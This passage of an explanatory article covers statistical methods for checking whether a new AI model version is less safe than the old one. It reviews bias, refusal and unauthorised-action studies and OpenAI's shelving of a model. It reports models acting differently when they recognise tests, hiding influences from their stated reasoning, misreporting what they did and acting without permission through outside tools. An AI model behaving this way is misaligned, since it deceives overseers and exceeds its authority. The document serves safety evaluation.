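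Almost all the reduction in pairs comes from testing bad versions. If a fifth of new versions have a 2-point rise and the rest are unchanged, a test uses about 3,970 pairs on average instead of 5,000. The reduction will be very small for a team whose new versions are nearly always safe.

Clearing a safe version still takes many pairs because the team has to distinguish no rise from a rise of half a point, however large a regression in an unsafe version might have been. Early looks for clearance help somewhat. With five O'Brien–Fleming looks, a version as safe as the old one would need about 3,900 pairs on average, a fifth fewer than without them. The reduction would be larger for a version that is clearly safer than the old one.

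After deciding not to release the model, a team that wants to repair it may keep testing to find out which prompts cause the problem.

### Using harder prompts

Testing on prompts that are more likely to cause failures also reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose that 1% of users' requests are risky, that the old version fails on 10% of those and the new version on 20%, and that neither fails on the rest. The failure rate over all requests has then risen from 0.1% to 0.2%. Detecting the change would take 7,840 to 23,500 ordinary prompts, but only 70 to 230 risky ones.

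To convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use, the team has to know how common risky requests are and whether its prompts resemble them. Often it knows neither, in which case it can still show that the new version is less safe on those prompts, but it cannot estimate how many more failures users will see.

The way a team collects hard prompts can also favour one version. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If the team builds its test from 200 prompts on which the old version reliably failed, the new version will fail on only about two of them and look much safer, although it is not. Prompts from successful attacks on the old version have the same bias, which gets worse if the developers train the new version on them. The team should search for failures in both versions with equal effort, or take prompts from a source that does not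 depend on either version.

An attacker does not choose prompts at random, so the 3/n bound does not apply to attacks. A version that passes 3,000 randomly chosen prompts may still have a weakness that a determined person could find in an afternoon.

Behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour in use. Real tasks can be longer than test tasks and give the model access to other tools, and a model may respond differently if it can tell it is being tested. If a new version recognises tests more often, its measured failure rate could fall without any change in real use, and adding more test prompts would not correct this. A partial remedy is to run both versions on a sample of real requests and show users only the old version's answers, though this is harder for agents whose actions change something in the world.

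A model's stated reasoning doesn't reliably show what influenced its answer either. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. When the identity changed its answer, the model mentioned that identity in its reasoning 18% to 89% of the time, depending on the identity. When they also told it to hide the identity, the model stopped mentioning it, but its answers shifted at least as much.

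### Three published designs

The main part of the same study, by Arcuschin and colleagues, was a large paired search for biases that affect a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications but that the model does not give as a reason. One AI model proposed concepts to test, such as gender or a formal tone, and another wrote two variants of each application that differed only in the concept being tested. Each pair therefore compares two inputs to one model, not two versions of a model.

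They tested each concept with McNemar's test on a maximum of 766 to 2,500 pairs, of which 5% to 20% were decisive. Because they tested about 30 to 190 concepts per model, they used a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance level per concept to between 0.0003 and 0.0016. They could reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points or more. They checked the results in four to six stages, using O'Brien–Fleming spending for early detection and a futility rule that dropped a concept once its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Early stopping cut the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost by a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. They found 52 unstated biases across seven models, averaging 3.4 points.

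As described, the stopping rule compares each p-value with the total error budget spent so far, instead of converting that total into a threshold for the current look. This makes the false positive rate somewhat higher than intended, though at most double. Because the levels were so strict, the error probably changed few results.

The published intervals are a bigger problem. The Agresti–Caffo method behind them treats the two sets of decisions as independent samples, so only 67% of the intervals exclude zero, even though all 52 biases passed a strict test. For instance, changing the stated ethnicity in 1,490 loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for minority applicants by 6.0 points. The published interval is 2.7 to 9.3 points, but the p-value from McNemar's test implies a paired interval of about 4.4 to 7.6.

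The design suits a search whose findings have to be credible. Arcuschin and colleagues say they chose to avoid false positives even if that meant missing some real biases. A release check should usually accept more false positives instead, because each correction for multiple comparisons makes a real regression harder to detect.

Comparing a bias between two versions would also take more data, because each version has to judge both variants of every application. If 10% of pairs are decisive for each version and the noise in the two versions is independent, detecting an increase in bias from 3 to 5 points takes about 3,900 applications, or 15,700 answers.

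Alseelawi and Aljumaily used a power analysis to change their design before collecting any data. Their *Qistas* protocol includes pairs of harmless requests that differ only in the social group they mention, to test whether a model refuses one more often. They had planned 30 pairs. If 30% of those were decisive, the test would reliably detect a difference only if about 91% of the decisive pairs went the same way, so they raised the number to 50, which lowered the required share to 84%. The smallest detectable difference over all pairs fell from about 25 points to about 20, which is still very large. They acknowledge that the test can only find strong asymmetries, and they require every null result to be reported with the smallest effect the test could have found.

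The protocol also runs the whole test twice and counts a difference as supported only if it is significant in both runs. This reduces the risk of a false finding of unfairness but makes a real difference easier to miss. The published paper describes the plan and a review of the prompts, and no model had been tested by October 2026. The plan includes no confirmatory comparison between models.

With 45 scenarios in each comparison, SudoBench can reliably detect differences of at least 18.5 points if ten pairs are decisive and 42.4 points if all 45 are. This sensitivity was enough for its main findings, because giving models information about authorisation often changed the results by 40 points or more. Of 136 significant results, 127 were at least as large as the minimum detectable difference.

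The null results are much weaker. *SudoBench* interprets a small difference as a small or absent effect when the comparison has many decisive pairs. But in one such comparison, MiMo v2.5 Pro carried out unauthorised requests 2.2 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from 17.8 points more often to 15.6 points less often. A version could become much less safe without this test detecting it. Even a model that refused all 45 unauthorised requests could have a true failure rate of 6.4%.

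### What developers and government testers report

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing the model with its predecessor. The company had planned to launch it in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

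OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model because it had regressed in two areas, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, so a comparison based only on capability would have favoured releasing it.

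This explanation gives the direction of both changes, but not their size or how certain OpenAI was of them. It also doesn't specify whether "the bar" was a margin relative to the old model, a fixed ceiling or a judgement by the safety team. The number of behaviours OpenAI compared matters too, because if two equally safe versions go through 20 independent tests at the one-sided 5% level, there is a 26% chance that at least two will show a regression.

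OpenAI may still have been right to cancel the release. When a bad release would do much more harm than a delay, a company can reasonably hold a model back on evidence that would not be significant at the 5% level. Outsiders need the numbers more when a company releases a model and says its safety has not declined, because that claim requires a margin and enough data to support it.

Collecting that much data on agents can be very expensive. Detecting a rise in unauthorised actions from 5% to 10% takes between 150 and 460 paired tasks, depending on how often both versions fail on the same task. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars. At $200 per attempt, running 460 tasks on both versions would cost $184,000.

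The same paper says that most evaluations still report average scores without a systematic measure of uncertainty. Its software, optstop, usually requires an interval narrower than 5 points before it stops. When a score is below 1%, the interval must be narrower than 1 point, so the evaluation runs longer. This safeguard is meant for rare successes, but it could also help to catch rare failures.

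The safeguard only works if the evaluation counts failures as 1 and safe answers as 0. If safe answers count as 1, a model that is safe 99.5% of the time has a high score, so the safeguard never applies. By a simple calculation with a flat prior, about 80 safe answers in a row would then make the interval narrow enough to stop, while the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. With the safeguard, stopping on interval width would take about 420 answers, which lowers that bound to 0.7%. None of the nine evaluations in the paper's main experiment triggered the safeguard, because even the lowest score was about 5%, so the evidence for it comes from separate tests.

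A developer could let others check a safety comparison by publishing, for each behaviour, how many prompts both versions failed, how many each version failed alone, and how many neither failed. It would also need to state its margin, when it set that margin, how many behaviours it tested, how often it looked at the results, and how people checked the judge. It could publish these counts without releasing any dangerous prompts or answers.
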